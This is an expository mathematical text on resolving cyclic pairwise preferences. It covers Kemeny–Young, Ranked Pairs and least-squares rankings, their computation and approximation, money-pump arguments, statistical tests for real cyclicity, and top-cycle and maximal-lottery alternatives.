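The exponent $p$ sets how many weak reversals count as much as one strong reversal. With $p = 1$, which is the Kemeny–Young rule, reversing a margin of 10 counts as much as reversing two margins of 5. With $p = 2$, it counts as much as reversing four. As $p$ approaches zero, every term approaches 1, so the sum approaches the number of reversals, as in Slater's rule.

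For a large enough $p$, the $p$-th power of each margin exceeds the sum of the $p$-th powers of all smaller margins. Reversing one margin is then worse than reversing all the smaller ones together. The best ranking therefore keeps the largest margin, then the next largest if possible, and so on, as Ranked Pairs does. The proof assumes that the margins are all different and nonzero.

With the second set of margins, the best ranking is A, B, C, D when $p$ is below about 0.62; B, C, D, A when $p$ is between 0.62 and 1.69; and D, A, B, C when $p$ is above 1.69. With the original margins, A, B, C, D is best for every $p$.

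Minimising only the largest reversed margin differs slightly from Ranked Pairs because it can leave several rankings tied. In the original election, the order A, C, D keeps the largest reversed margin down to 7 wherever we put B. Ranked Pairs also uses the smaller margins, which determine B's place.

Three conditions make the penalty for a reversal a multiple of a power of the margin's size. The penalty is a continuous function $f$ of that size, larger margins never have smaller penalties, and multiplying all the margins by the same number multiplies all the penalties by the same factor. Unless every penalty is zero, the last condition means that $f(xy) = f(x)f(y)/f(1)$, which only multiples of powers satisfy among continuous functions. These conditions don't determine the exponent $p$.

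A model of voters' errors can determine which judgements to reverse. It assumes that there is a true ranking and that each voter judges each pair independently, with the same probability $q > 1/2$ of being right. Each vote that contradicts a proposed ranking multiplies the likelihood of the observed votes under that ranking by $(1-q)/q$, which is less than 1, so the most likely ranking is the one that contradicts the fewest votes. This is the Kemeny–Young ranking, because reversing a majority with a margin of $x$ contradicts $x$ more votes than keeping it. However, voters who judge every pair independently can have cyclic preferences, so the model doesn't fit an election in which every voter submits a ranking.

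### Ties between rankings

Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, all by the same amount. The rankings ABC, BCA and CAB each reverse one preference, and the other three each reverse two. All three rules therefore leave these three rankings tied. As with least squares, we need a tie-break to choose one.

Near a tie, a small change in the votes can change the ranking a lot. *A geometric examination of Kemeny's rule* (Saari and Merlin, 2000) gives an example in which four voters rank A, B, C, four rank C, A, B, and two rank B, C, A. A beats B by 6, B beats C by 2, and C beats A by 2. The Kemeny–Young rule can reverse either of the two smaller margins. Reversing C's win over A gives A, B, C, with C last, while reversing B's win over C gives C, A, B, with C first. If each group is 100 times larger, a single voter out of the thousand can decide between these two rankings.

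Slater's rule ignores the sizes of the margins, so it produces ties more often than rules that use them. Any circular triad on its own leaves three tied rankings, even if one margin is much smaller than the other two.

### Adding and removing candidates

Removing any one of the four candidates changed the least-squares order of the others. The Kemeny–Young rule is more stable. Removing the first or last item leaves the order of the rest optimal, because that item's comparisons add the same penalty however we arrange the others. Aazami and Bray prove this for every $p$.

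Jiang and colleagues consider this kind of consistency a major advantage of the Kemeny–Young rule, but it doesn't extend to items in the middle of the ranking. If C withdraws, the remaining candidates form a cycle in which A beats B by 1, B beats D by 3 and D beats A by 7. The rule then reverses A's win over B and ranks the three B, D, A, so A falls from first to last.

Adding a copy of an item can also change the winner. Suppose A beats B by 5, B beats C by 7 and C beats A by 9. The Kemeny–Young rule reverses the margin of 5 and ranks B first. Now add a copy of B that loses to B by 1 and has the same margins as B against A and C. Placing both B and its copy above A would reverse two margins of 5, a total of 10, so the rule instead reverses C's margin of 9 over A. The ranking becomes A, B, the copy, C, and B is no longer first. Ranked Pairs avoids this because it still keeps the margins of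 9 and 7 first, which leaves B on top.

### How far can Kemeny–Young and least squares differ?

For complete margins, least squares gives the same ranking as the Borda count. Saari and Merlin showed that this ranking can differ from the Kemeny–Young ranking in any way, subject to only two restrictions: the Borda count always ranks the Kemeny–Young winner above the Kemeny–Young loser, and the Kemeny–Young rule always ranks the Borda winner above the Borda loser.

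When the Kemeny–Young ranking is unique, there is a short proof that least squares, which orders items by row sum, places its first item above its last. Moving the first item to last place reverses its order relative to every other item. The total margin of the reversed judgements then increases by the item's winning margins minus its losing margins, which is its row sum. This increase must be positive because the original ranking is the only one that minimises the total. By the same argument, the last item's row sum is negative.

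In the original election, the Kemeny–Young winner A has a row sum of 5 and the loser D has −5. The least-squares winner B is second in the Kemeny–Young ranking, and the least-squares loser C is third. With more candidates, the theorem allows the winner under one rule to finish second to last under the other.

Saari and Merlin explain the difference geometrically. Least squares finds the closest matrix whose sizes add up, while the Kemeny–Young rule finds the closest one whose directions fit a ranking. The Kemeny–Young rule measures distance by absolute changes. In the election, reducing D's margin over A from 7 to 0 is enough to remove the conflict. Making the sizes add up as well requires absolute changes of at least 27.

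They still prefer the Borda count. They object that the cyclic part of the margins affects the Kemeny–Young ranking, as if it came from nonexistent voters with cyclic preferences. This extends Saari's argument that the cyclic part should count as a tie, and Risse's reply applies here too.

### Finding the best ranking

We can represent each pair by an arrow from the winner to the loser, weighted by the margin. A *feedback arc set* is a set of arrows whose removal leaves no cycles. Finding the set with the smallest total weight is the same as finding the Kemeny–Young ranking. After we remove that set, some ranking agrees with all the remaining arrows. That ranking must reverse every removed arrow, because otherwise we could put the arrow back and get a set with less total weight. If every arrow has a weight of 1, the problem becomes Slater's rule.

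This problem is *NP-hard*, which means that a fast algorithm for every case would also give fast algorithms for a large class of other problems for which nobody has found one. Coppersmith, Fleischer and Rudra, in *Ordering by weighted number of wins gives a good ranking*, recount that researchers had long suspected that the problem was NP-hard for tournaments before Ailon, Charikar and Newman proved a version that used random choices, and Alon removed the randomness. Finding the Kemeny–Young ranking is NP-hard even with four voters. Ranked Pairs is much easier to compute if no margins are tied, because it only needs to sort the comparisons by margin and check whether each one would create a cycle.

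NP-hardness concerns how the work grows in the worst case, and moderate numbers of items are manageable. Eighteen items have about 6.4 quadrillion possible rankings, but we don't have to check each one. The judgements we must reverse to place an item last in a group depend only on which other items are in the group, not on their order. We can therefore find the best ranking of every pair, then use those results to find the best ranking of every group of three, and so on. Eighteen items have only 262,144 groups, and Liu, Chen and Yan solved such cases in 0.44 seconds on a single processor thread in *Close and Sort* (2026). Each additional item slightly more than doubles the work, so this method soon becomes impractical, but other exact methods can exploit the structure of the data.

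If every item in one group beats every item outside it, the group belongs on top and we can rank the two groups separately. A long list in which only neighbouring items form cycles therefore splits into several small problems. Another option is integer programming, which represents each preference by a variable that is 0 or 1 and adds constraints that rule out cycles. *Faster Algorithms for Feedback Arc Set Tournament, Kemeny Rank Aggregation and Betweenness* (2010) studies exact algorithms whose running time depends mainly on how far the best ranking departs from the judgements, so they are fast when the judgements are almost free of conflict.

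### How good is a quick approximation?

We can also accept a ranking that is close to the best. Coppersmith and colleagues prove that ordering the items by their weighted number of wins, as the Borda count does, contradicts at most five times as many votes as the Kemeny–Young ranking.

To see why, let $w_{ij}$ be the fraction of voters who prefer $i$ to $j$, so that $w_{ij} + w_{ji} = 1$. Let $\sigma(v)$ be the number of items that a ranking $\sigma$ places above $v$, let $L(v)$ be the sum of the fractions by which $v$ loses to the other items, and let $C(\sigma)$ be the ranking's total cost. Then $\sigma(v)$ and $L(v)$ can differ only because $v$ has some votes against items above it or loses some votes to items below it. The ranking contradicts all of these votes, and each of them involves two items, so

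$$\sum_v |\sigma(v) - L(v)| \le 2C(\sigma).$$

Let $O$ be the best ranking and $B$ the Borda ranking. The left side is at most $2C(O)$ for $O$, and it is no larger for $B$ because sorting the items by their losses minimises the sum. The positions in the two rankings therefore differ by at most $4C(O)$ in total. The costs of two rankings never differ by more than the total difference in positions, so $C(B) \le 5C(O)$.

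The factor of five can't be improved, because Coppersmith and colleagues construct tournaments in which ordering by wins contradicts almost five times as many judgements as the best ranking, however we break ties. These examples are artificial, and the ratio is often much smaller. With the 27 voters constructed earlier for the election, A, B, C, D contradicts 70 pairwise votes and B, A, D, C contradicts 80, a ratio of 1.14.

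The guarantee applies to the total number of contradicted votes, including the minority votes that any ranking must contradict. In the election, there are 63 of these. If we leave them out, only the reversed margins remain, 7 and 17, and the ratio rises to 2.4. The ratio can even be infinite, as in the earlier example with three voters for A, B, C and two for B, C, A, where the Kemeny–Young ranking reverses no majority but the Borda count reverses one. *Approximation Schemes for the Betweenness Problem in Tournaments and Related Ranking Problems* (2009) makes the general point that subtracting the weight common to both directions keeps the same best rankings but changes the approximation problem.

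Other quick methods have better guarantees. One chooses the voter's ranking that has the fewest total disagreements with all the voters, which is at most twice the minimum possible. In the election, this finds the best ranking, A, B, C, D, because two of the 27 voters submitted it. Another method picks an item at random, puts the items that beat it above it and the rest below, and repeats this within each group. For Slater's rule, it reverses on average at most three times the minimum number of judgements. Kenyon-Mathieu and Schudy (2006) found a *polynomial-time approximation scheme* for both Slater's rule and the Kemeny–Young rule. It can get within any chosen percentage of the minimum in polynomial time, although smaller percentages take longer.

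### Cyclic preferences with a fast exact solution

Some cyclic matrices are easy to solve exactly. Liu and colleagues consider log matrices in which every item $i$ has two numbers, $x_i$ and $y_i$, and

$$X_{ij} = x_i y_j - y_i x_j.$$

We can picture each item as an arrow in a plane. An item beats every item whose arrow lies less than half a turn counterclockwise from its own. Three arrows of equal length, 120 degrees apart, form a pure cycle. If every $y_i$ equals 1, the formula becomes $x_i - x_j$, so consistent matrices are a special case.

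To find the Kemeny–Young ranking, add a closing arrow that makes all the arrows sum to zero. Then sort the arrows counterclockwise by direction and read off the items, starting just after the closing arrow. Liu and colleagues give this example, with the items renamed here:

| Item | Arrow | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| P | (4, −3) | 323° |
| Q | (1, 3) | 72° |
| R | (−3, −4) | 233° |
| S | (0, 2) | 90° |
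| Closing arrow | (−2, 2) | 135° |

Starting after 135° gives the order R, P, Q, S. This ranking reverses Q's win over R by 5 and S's win over R by 6, for a total of 11. Slater's rule ranks the items P, Q, S, R, which reverses only R's win over P, but that win is by 25.

The method works because a ranking sets the order in which we lay the arrows end to end. An arrow from the end back to the start closes them into a polygon, and twice its signed area equals the total of the margins that the ranking preserves minus the total of those it reverses. Sorting the arrows by direction makes the polygon convex, which gives it the largest possible area. Sorting is fast even for many thousands of items.

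Most cyclic matrices don't have this form. A four-item matrix has it only if $X_{AB}X_{CD} - X_{AC}X_{BD} + X_{AD}X_{BC} = 0$. In the original election, the left side is 9 − 33 − 35 = −59. When a matrix doesn't have this form, we can apply the method to the closest matrix that does, but the resulting ranking may not be the best. The method also needs complete data.

Liu and colleagues tested this approximation on comparisons of AI systems in which language models had graded the systems' answers. They formed 3,600 matrices, each with seven systems and five questions, and 35% contained a cycle of three. On these cyclic matrices, the approximation reversed more preference strength than the best ranking did. The excess averaged 2.8% of the total strength of all preferences, compared with 4.9% for the Borda count. Counting wins did slightly better than the approximation over all 3,600 matrices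 because it was better on the acyclic ones. With only seven items, the best ranking can be found exactly, so the approximation's speed matters only for longer lists.

The exact best ranking of the observed data isn't always the one we want. Liu and colleagues generated true preferences of the special form for 14 items and sampled a few noisy comparisons of each pair. In 69% of cases with four comparisons per pair, the approximation came closer to the best ranking of the true preferences than the exact Kemeny–Young ranking of the noisy data did, because the exact method had fitted some of the noise. But the simulation favours the approximation, since the true preferences had the form the approximation assumes.

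*Tournament Ranking* (2026) gives another exact algorithm for a weighted feedback arc set problem. It runs in polynomial time, $O(n^9)$, but doubling the number of items can multiply the running time by about 500.

### Asking the judge again

If the judgements come from one person, we can ask that person to reconsider some of them. Mikhailov and Siraj, in *Improving the Ordinal Inconsistency of Pairwise Comparison Matrices*, look for the preferences that cause the most circular triads. The win counts are enough to find them. If $i$ beats $j$, reversing that preference takes one win from $i$ and gives it to $j$. By the formula for the number of circular triads, this removes

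$$w_j - w_i + 1$$

of them, where $w_i$ and $w_j$ are the win counts before the change. The most suspicious preferences are therefore wins by items with few wins over items with many. In the election, D has one win and A has two, so reversing D's win over A removes both circular triads. No other reversal removes more than one.

Mikhailov and Siraj reverse the preference whose reversal removes the most circular triads, and repeat until none are left. If several preferences tie, they choose the one that fits worst with the indirect comparisons. In their example, five items form four circular triads, although the consistency ratio is 0.083, which passes the usual check. Reversing item 4's win over item 3 removes two of the triads, and reversing item 5's win over item 3 removes the other two. The consistency ratio falls to 0.055.

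These two changes put item 3 in first place, but another pair of changes would put it last. Item 3 beats items 1 and 2 and loses to items 4 and 5, each by a ratio of 4 to 3. Instead of reversing its two losses, we could reverse its two wins:

| Judgements reversed | Ranking | Consistency ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 4 over 3 and 5 over 3 | 3, 1, 2, 5, 4 | 0.055 |
| 3 over 1 and 3 over 2 | 1, 2, 5, 4, 3 | 0.055 |

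Both repairs reverse two judgements of the same strength, so they tie under Slater's rule and the Kemeny–Young rule. Their consistency ratios are also exactly equal, because item 3 beats every other item by the same ratio after one repair and loses to every other item by that ratio after the other. The algorithm puts item 3 first only because 4 over 3 has a misfit score of 1.12, slightly higher than the 1.06 for 3 over 1. We can't determine from these numbers whether item 3 is the best or the worst, though the judge may know.

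A program can show the judge the worst triad and let the judge decide what to change, instead of reversing preferences automatically. Holsztyński and Koczkodaj (1996), in *Convergence of inconsistency algorithms for the pairwise comparisons*, give an example in which a judge rates A twice as good as B, B three times as good as C, and A five times as good as C. The judge could resolve the conflict by changing the five to six, but decides that B is only 2.5 times as good as C. Two more corrections elsewhere in the four-item table make it fully consistent.

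The revised table rates A as 2 times as good as B, 5 times as good as C and 4 times as good as D. Applying least squares to the original answers gives 1.94, 5.41 and 3.82 and the same ranking, so the extra questions made little difference in this example.

When a computer repairs one triad at a time, the corrections lead to the least-squares matrix. Holsztyński and Koczkodaj regard their proof of this as encouraging for human judges too, but the proof doesn't apply to a judge who can change any answer by any amount.

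The revised answers are not necessarily more accurate. Holsztyński and Koczkodaj say they saw judgements refined in lengthy practical experiments, but they report no measurements. Mikhailov and Siraj report a lower consistency ratio, which shows that the answers fit together better but not that they are closer to the truth, since the two opposite repairs of their example lower the ratio equally. A judge who sees the conflict may change whichever answer removes it.

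A better test would use items with known values, such as the areas of countries on a map, and compare errors before and after revision. It would also need a control group that reconsiders randomly chosen answers, because a second look might help even without information about cycles.

### Fitting scores to a chosen ranking

Least squares can reverse preferences even after the cycles are removed. In the five-item example, item 3 beats every other item after the first repair, but least squares ranks it second, behind item 1.

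*Incomplete Analytic Hierarchy Process with Minimum Weighted Ordinal Violations* (2019) solves this problem in two steps. The first step chooses a ranking that respects as many of the judge's preferences as possible, giving more weight to stronger ones. This is essentially the Kemeny–Young rule, extended to ties and missing comparisons. The second step finds the least-squares scores that agree with this ranking and requires each item's score to exceed the next item's by at least a small amount $\varepsilon$.

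In the election, the first step gives A, B, C, D. Least squares alone puts B above A and D above C, so the second step moves each of these pairs together until the scores are in the right order:

| | A | B | C | D | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares | 1.25 | 1.75 | −1.75 | −1.25 | 249 |
| With the ranking fixed, as $\varepsilon$ approaches 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 | −1.5 | −1.5 | 250 |

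Fixing the ranking barely increases the error, but the scores for A and B now differ only by the gap we imposed, as do the scores for C and D. The scores put A and B well ahead of C and D. Within each pair, the order comes from the first step and the size of the gap comes from our choice of $\varepsilon$.

The first step can still produce ties. *Incomplete Analytic Hierarchy Process with Minimum Weighted Ordinal Violations* proves that the solution is unique if no two cycles share a judgement and every cycle has a single weakest preference. This condition is sufficient but not necessary, since the election has only one best ranking even though its cycles share D's win over A.

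In simulations, the two-step method reversed fewer judgements than least squares, the eigenvector method and two others, and the difference grew as the judgements became noisier. Its scores usually fitted the sizes of the judgements slightly less well than those from least squares. We would expect these results from a method designed to avoid reversals. The simulated judgements came from known weights with random errors added, so the simulations could have shown which method best recovered the original order. But the study compared the results only with the noisy judgements, and reversing fewer of them doesn't necessarily make a ranking more accurate.

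## Should a cycle be removed at all?

Every method so far produces a ranking, so each must overrule at least one judgement in every cycle. That is reasonable if the cycle is a mistake, or if cyclic preferences are irrational even when sincere. But if the cycle correctly describes what a person or an electorate prefers, any ranking misstates some of the comparisons.

### The money pump

The best-known argument against cyclic preferences comes from a 1955 article by Donald Davidson, J. C. C. McKinsey and Patrick Suppes. *Money Pumps, Diachronic and Synchronic* (Levy 2014) retells their example. Mr. S. can be a full professor at $5,000 (A), an associate professor at $5,500 (B) or an assistant professor at $6,000 (C). He prefers A to B and B to C because moving up one rank is worth $500 to him, but he prefers C to A because moving up from assistant to full professor isn't worth $1,000 to him.

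Suppose he holds A. The head of department offers him C for a small fee, and he accepts. He then pays a second fee to exchange C for B, and a third to exchange B for A. He now has the post he started with and less money, and the head of department can repeat the same offers.

This version works only on someone who doesn't look ahead, as Johan Gustafsson shows in *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022). If Mr. S. knows that three offers are coming, he can predict that he would accept the last one, so exchanging C for B would leave him with A minus a fee. He prefers C to that, so he accepts the first offer, refuses the second and ends up with C, which he prefers to A.

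Gustafsson then rearranges the offers so that foresight no longer helps. Mr. S. again starts with A, and accepting any offer ends the sequence:

1. He can pay a small fee and keep A.
2. If he refuses, he can exchange A for B.
3. If he refuses again, he can exchange A for C.

If he refused all three offers, he would end up with A and pay nothing. But at the third offer he would take C, because he prefers it to A. At the second, he is therefore choosing between B and C, so he would take B. At the first, he is choosing between B and A minus the fee, and he pays the fee if it is small enough.

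The argument assumes only that a person with cyclic preferences chooses rationally at every point he can reach by rational choices, and that he expects to keep doing so at those points. If adding a small amount of money to either option also doesn't change his preferences, Gustafsson can extend the sequence until the person pays more than $1,000,000.

One reply is that Mr. S. isn't irrational to pay, because he can't control what he will choose later. Gustafsson agrees that the payment is rational given the preferences. The argument is against the preferences, since they are why Mr. S. can't trust himself to keep A.

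Edward McClennen replies that Mr. S. can decide in advance to refuse every offer and then stick to the plan. This would save him money, but at the third offer he would have to turn down C while preferring it to what he has. Gustafsson assumes that a rational choice depends only on the options still open, which rules out such a plan. Anyone who thinks an earlier resolution can be a good reason to act will reject that assumption.

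A third reply is that ending up with A minus a fee is a worse outcome if Mr. S. could have had A for nothing. If so, he may refuse the first offer without contradicting his stated preferences. But with enough distinctions of this kind between outcomes, we could explain away any cycle. Gustafsson allows a distinction between two outcomes only if it can be rational to prefer one to the other.

Gustafsson had also proposed a version without trades. Mr. S. must choose once from all three posts, and whichever he takes, he prefers another. Levy answers that preferences between pairs need not determine a choice among three. In an example from John Broome, Maurice prefers visiting Rome to mountaineering, mountaineering to staying at home, and staying at home to visiting Rome. He thinks that staying at home looks cowardly if the alternative is mountaineering, but not if it is Rome. Offered all three,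 he can happily choose Rome, which would look cultured rather than cowardly. Levy's answer has less force against the rearranged offers, because looking ahead reduces each to a choice between two options.

Birnbaum and Schmidt (2010) report that most theorists consider violations of transitivity irrational. Even if those theorists are right, the money pump doesn't show which preference Mr. S. should change. Reversing any one of his three preferences would protect him, and each reversal gives a different ranking.

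The argument is also weaker against an electorate. The 27 voters constructed earlier would replace A with D by 17 votes to 10, D with B by 15 to 12, and B with A by 14 to 13. If the last change carried a fee too small to affect anyone's vote, they would pay it and end up back with A, even though every voter has a ranking and votes according to it. The example is a good reason not to make a series of decisions by separate majority votes, but it doesn't show that any of the margins is wrong.

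### When someone needs an order anyway

Some decisions require a ranking or a set of weights even if the judgements contain a cycle. Suppose a foundation has to divide a budget among four projects, and its comparisons match the election's margins. The comparisons alone don't supply a division, but with ratios of $e^{X_{ij}/10}$, the least-squares weights would give 28% to A, 29% to B, 21% to C and 22% to D.

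A person who has to choose may also want to remove the cycle. Rubinstein and Segal (2012) describe someone facing three options in a cycle as "frozen", because each option has a better alternative. They suggest this may lead the person to reconsider their preferences and probably change them.

Removing a cycle is easiest to justify when the cycle is only noise, because fitting scores then uses the other comparisons to correct a mistake. A judge with a fixed ranking often produces cycles among nearly equal items, and Regenwetter and colleagues find no unambiguous evidence that individuals have cyclic preferences.

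These reasons apply to different situations. Needing to set a budget is a reason to choose some set of weights, but it isn't evidence that the judgements were mistaken. Many decisions require only a winner or a shortlist, which we can choose without ranking all the alternatives.

### Cyclic preferences without a mistake

The economist Peter Fishburn argued that cyclic preferences can be sincere and well considered. *Nontransitive Preferences in Decision Theory* (Fishburn, 1991) surveys models of such preferences in consumer choice, game theory and decisions under risk. His own theory, published in 1982, gives every pair of options a number $\phi_{ij}$, which is positive if the person prefers $i$ to $j$. Since $\phi_{ji} = -\phi_{ij}$, these numbers form a skew-symmetric table, like a log matrix.

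The theory extends the table to lotteries. If $p_i$ is the chance of receiving option $i$ from one lottery and $q_j$ the chance of receiving option $j$ from another, the person prefers the first lottery when

$$\phi(p,q) = \sum_i \sum_j p_i q_j \phi_{ij} > 0.$$

Standard expected utility theory is the special case of Fishburn's theory in which $\phi_{ij} = u_i - u_j$, as *Welfare Maximization Entices Participation* (2015) explains, so it requires the table to be consistent. Fishburn's theory drops that requirement and also the independence axiom, which requires a preference between two lotteries to stay the same when we mix both with the same third lottery.

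A person might have such preferences because of regret. They may judge a gamble by comparing its payout with what the rejected gamble would have paid, so its value depends on the alternative. According to *Arrovian Aggregation of Convex Preferences* (2017), Fishburn's theory coincides with regret theory when the outcomes of the two gambles are independent.

A person with cyclic preferences of this kind can still make a choice, because there is always a lottery over the options to which they prefer no other lottery, even though every single option may lose to another. *Efficient and Envy-free Random Assignment Beyond Expected Utility* (2026) proves that people with these preferences can always reach an equilibrium in a market where they use artificial budgets to buy chances of receiving objects.

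This partly answers the objection that a person with cyclic preferences can't choose, but it doesn't stop the money pump. Mr. S. has the same preferences among the three posts as before, so he still pays to keep A. The best lottery is also best only before the draw, because whichever post he draws, he would prefer another.

Majority cycles can arise even when no voter has unusual preferences. Jiang and colleagues stress that cyclic inconsistencies need not come from error and may be inherent in the data. In the election, 17 of the 27 voters prefer D to A, and a perfect recount would give the same result. We may have good reasons to elect A, but it would be false to report that the majority prefers A to D.

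### Testing whether the cyclic part is real

If someone answers the same questions many times, random errors tend to average out, while a real cyclic part remains. Singh and Davidov (2026) base a statistical test on this idea in *Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data*. They assume that each answer about $i$ and $j$ is a fixed true value plus an error, and that the errors are independent with mean zero and the same variance $\sigma^2$. They test the hypothesis that each true value is the difference between the scores of $i$ and $j$.

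Let $n_{ij}$ be the number of answers about a pair and $\bar X_{ij}$ their average. After fitting scores $\hat s_i$ by weighted least squares, the test statistic is

$$R = \sum_{i<j} n_{ij}\left(\bar X_{ij} - \hat s_i + \hat s_j\right)^2.$$

$R$ is the squared size of the cyclic part, with more weight on pairs that have more answers. If the score-difference model is correct and the errors are normally distributed, $R/\sigma^2$ follows a chi-squared distribution. Its degrees of freedom equal the number of independent loops, which is the number of compared pairs minus $(n-1)$. A value of $R/\sigma^2$ far above what is expected under this distribution is evidence of a real cyclic part. If the errors aren't normal, the test needs many answers about each pair.

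If the six entries of the running example were averages of repeated measurements instead of votes, we could apply the test to them. The squared cyclic part is 249 and the 5% threshold for three independent loops is 7.8, so the test would reject score differences if the standard error of each average were below about 5.6. With noisier averages, the same cycles could easily be due to chance. We can't apply this calculation to the election, because each voter contributes to all six margins, so the margins' errors wouldn't be independent.

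We normally estimate the noise level from the spread of repeated answers about the same pair. With one answer per pair there is no spread, but Singh and Davidov show that the test is still possible if we know $\sigma^2$ from elsewhere, or if there are many items and we suspect only a small, known group of them. In the second case, we estimate the noise from the other items. Choosing the group is hard, and they leave open how to do it reliably.

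The test uses much more information than a count of circular triads. Singh and Davidov simulated 30 items with ten comparisons per pair and a true cyclic part made of two overlapping triads. At the 5% level, their test detected the cyclic part 82% of the time, compared with 8% for Kendall and Babington Smith's triad count and 50% for a version of the count that uses the sizes of the preferences.

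This advantage is smaller when some pairs are compared much more often than others. In another simulation, a few pairs had 10 or 20 comparisons and most had only two or three. When there was one weak cyclic triad, the test found it 11% of the time when the sum included every pair and 68% of the time when it left out the rarely compared pairs.

Singh and Davidov also tested nine seasons of American professional basketball between 2015–16 and 2024–25. They rejected the score-difference model in every season. The largest p-value was 0.045, and in five seasons the reported p-value was zero, based on 100,000 simulations.

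The teams involved in cycles changed a lot from year to year. A team classed as cyclic in one season had a 51% chance of being classed as cyclic in the next, compared with 39% for a team that wasn't. The classification is rough, because two teams meet only a few times a season and chance can easily produce a cycle in so few games.

The test results are stronger evidence than the list of teams, but cycles in ability aren't the only possible explanation. Singh and Davidov (2024) note in *Modeling cyclicality and intransitivity in paired comparisons data* that score differences can also fail because strengths change over time or depend on circumstances. Injuries, trades and home advantage could all have this effect in basketball.

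### A cyclic part without a cycle

Even a real cyclic part doesn't imply that any preferences run in a circle. Singh and Davidov illustrate this by adding a pure cycle to a consistent matrix. In the consistent matrix, A leads B by 1, B leads C by 1 and A leads C by 2. The cycle adds $\beta$ to the first two leads and subtracts $\beta$ from the third:

| $\beta$ | A over B | B over C | A over C | Cyclic share of the squares | Result |
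|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0% | A, B, C |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 33% | A, B, C |
| 2 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 67% | A and C tie |
| 3 | 4 | 4 | −1 | 82% | cycle |

In this example, a cycle appears only when $\beta$ exceeds 2, so the cyclic part can account for up to two thirds of the squared total without reversing any preference. At $\beta = 1$, with enough data, the test would correctly reject the hypothesis that the leads are score differences, because no scores reproduce leads of 2, 2 and 1. But the ranking A, B, C agrees with all three judgements, so there is no cycle to remove.

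Whether a ranking exists depends on the signs of the true values. Estimating these values and their uncertainty with a model is a more direct way to find out than a test of fit.

### A Bradley–Terry model with cyclic terms

Okahara, Nakagawa and Sugasawa (2026), in *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley–Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory*, estimate the signs from records of wins and losses. In the ordinary Bradley–Terry model, the logarithm of the odds that $i$ beats $j$ is $s_i - s_j$. Their model adds a cyclic part and the effects of known characteristics of each pair. It is Bayesian, and its prior, the probability distribution assumed before seeing the data, pulls the cyclic terms strongly towards zero but allows large ones where the data support them.

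The result is a large sample of plausible sets of log-odds, and the share without a cycle is the probability that a ranking exists. In simulations with ten items and a substantial cyclic part, the new model's 95% intervals contained the true log-odds about 92% of the time, compared with 36% for the ordinary model. The simulated data came from the new model, so this comparison favours it.

Okahara and colleagues applied the model to 10,693 fights among ten canaries, recorded in 1936 and 1937. Every set of log-odds in the sample contained a cycle, so the estimated probability of a ranking was zero. In one cycle, a female dominated her mate, he dominated another male, and that male dominated her.

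Part of the explanation is biological. Being male multiplied a bird's odds against a female by about six, but it was a slight disadvantage against his own mate. Sex and mating explained 82% of the part that fits scores, but only 34% of the cyclic part. Some of the rest may come from combining fights over nine months, because dominance between males and females could reverse in the breeding season. The birds might then have had a ranking at any one time and a cycle only in the combined record.

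The second application had far less data, 503 encounters among nine guanacos (relatives of the llama). The estimated probability that a ranking exists was 0.63, so it would be premature either to remove a cycle or to conclude that one exists. The only adult male was still clearly at the bottom, so the data support that part of the order even though the whole order is in doubt.

### A top group instead of an order

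If a cycle is real, we can report a group of best items without ranking them against each other. The *top cycle* is the smallest group whose members all beat every item outside it. If one item beats all the others, it forms the top cycle by itself. We can then remove the top cycle and repeat this with the remaining items, which ranks the groups without contradicting any judgement between items in different groups.

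Okahara and colleagues use a cautious version of this method. Their *blockwise ranking* puts one block of items above another only if, in every comparison between the two blocks, the item from the higher block is sufficiently likely to be the winner. The finest such division is unique, and its first block is the top cycle if every pair has a clear winner.

The top cycle can include everything, which is its weakness. In the election, a cycle runs through all four candidates, so it eliminates none of them. The canaries also form a single block when the expected share of wrong claims between blocks is limited to 0.1%.

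The top cycle can include an item that every voter ranks below the same other item. Suppose three voters have the rankings A, B, C, D; D, A, B, C; and C, D, A, B. All three prefer A to B. But a majority prefers B to C, C to D, and D to A, so the top cycle contains all four items.

The *uncovered set* is more selective. Item X *covers* item Y if X beats Y and every item that Y beats. The uncovered set contains the items that no other item covers. In the last example, A covers B because A beats both B and C, and C is the only item B beats. If every voter prefers X to Y, then X always covers Y, because any voter who prefers Y to a third item must also prefer X to that third item.

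In the election, B covers C because B beats both C and D, the only candidate C beats. No candidate covers A, B or D, so these three form the uncovered set. If there are no ties, an uncovered item beats every other item either directly or through one intermediary. D, for example, loses to B and C but beats A, which beats both.

The uncovered set doesn't choose among A, B and D, and it ignores the sizes of the margins. We also can't simply place the excluded items below it, because C is excluded but beats D, a member of the set, by 9, the second-largest margin in the table. When several items are excluded, the set doesn't order them either.

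Choosing only uncovered options does not protect a person from the money pump. *Money-Pump Arguments* considers a person who plans to end up with any uncovered option. At the start of the original sequence of trades, A minus a fee is covered because A is still available. After the first two trades, A is no longer available without the fee, so A minus the fee is uncovered and the person may choose it.

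### The maximal lottery

Instead of choosing one item, we can choose among them at random with carefully selected probabilities. A *maximal lottery* is a set of probabilities that no item, and no other lottery, beats on average. For the election, it gives A a probability of 3/11, B 7/11, C 0 and D 1/11. We can check its average margin against each candidate:

| Opponent | Average margin of the lottery |
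|---|---|
| **A** | (3 × 0 + 7 × (−1) + 1 × 7)/11 = 0 |
| **B** | (3 × 1 + 7 × 0 + 1 × (−3))/11 = 0 |
| **C** | (3 × 11 + 7 × 5 + 1 × (−9))/11 = 5.4 |
| **D** | (3 × (−7) + 7 × 3 + 1 × 0)/11 = 0 |

The lottery ties with A, B and D and beats C. Its margin against any other lottery is a weighted average of its margins against these four options, so no lottery can beat it.

Such a lottery always exists. In a game where two players each name a candidate and the loser pays the winner the margin, the rules are the same for both players, so neither has an advantage. John von Neumann's minimax theorem then guarantees a lottery over the candidates that never loses on average. For the same reason, there is always a best lottery in Fishburn's theory. If one candidate beats all the others, the maximal lottery chooses that candidate with certainty, because any other lottery would lose to it on average.

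Ma and colleagues use a version of this game to compare AI systems separately for each prompt or task. They treat every system with a positive probability as a winner.

The probabilities don't rank the candidates as scores would, since A beats B even though B has more than twice A's probability. Each candidate's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two. A has 3/11 because B beats D by 3, B has 7/11 because D beats A by 7, and D has 1/11 because A beats B by 1.

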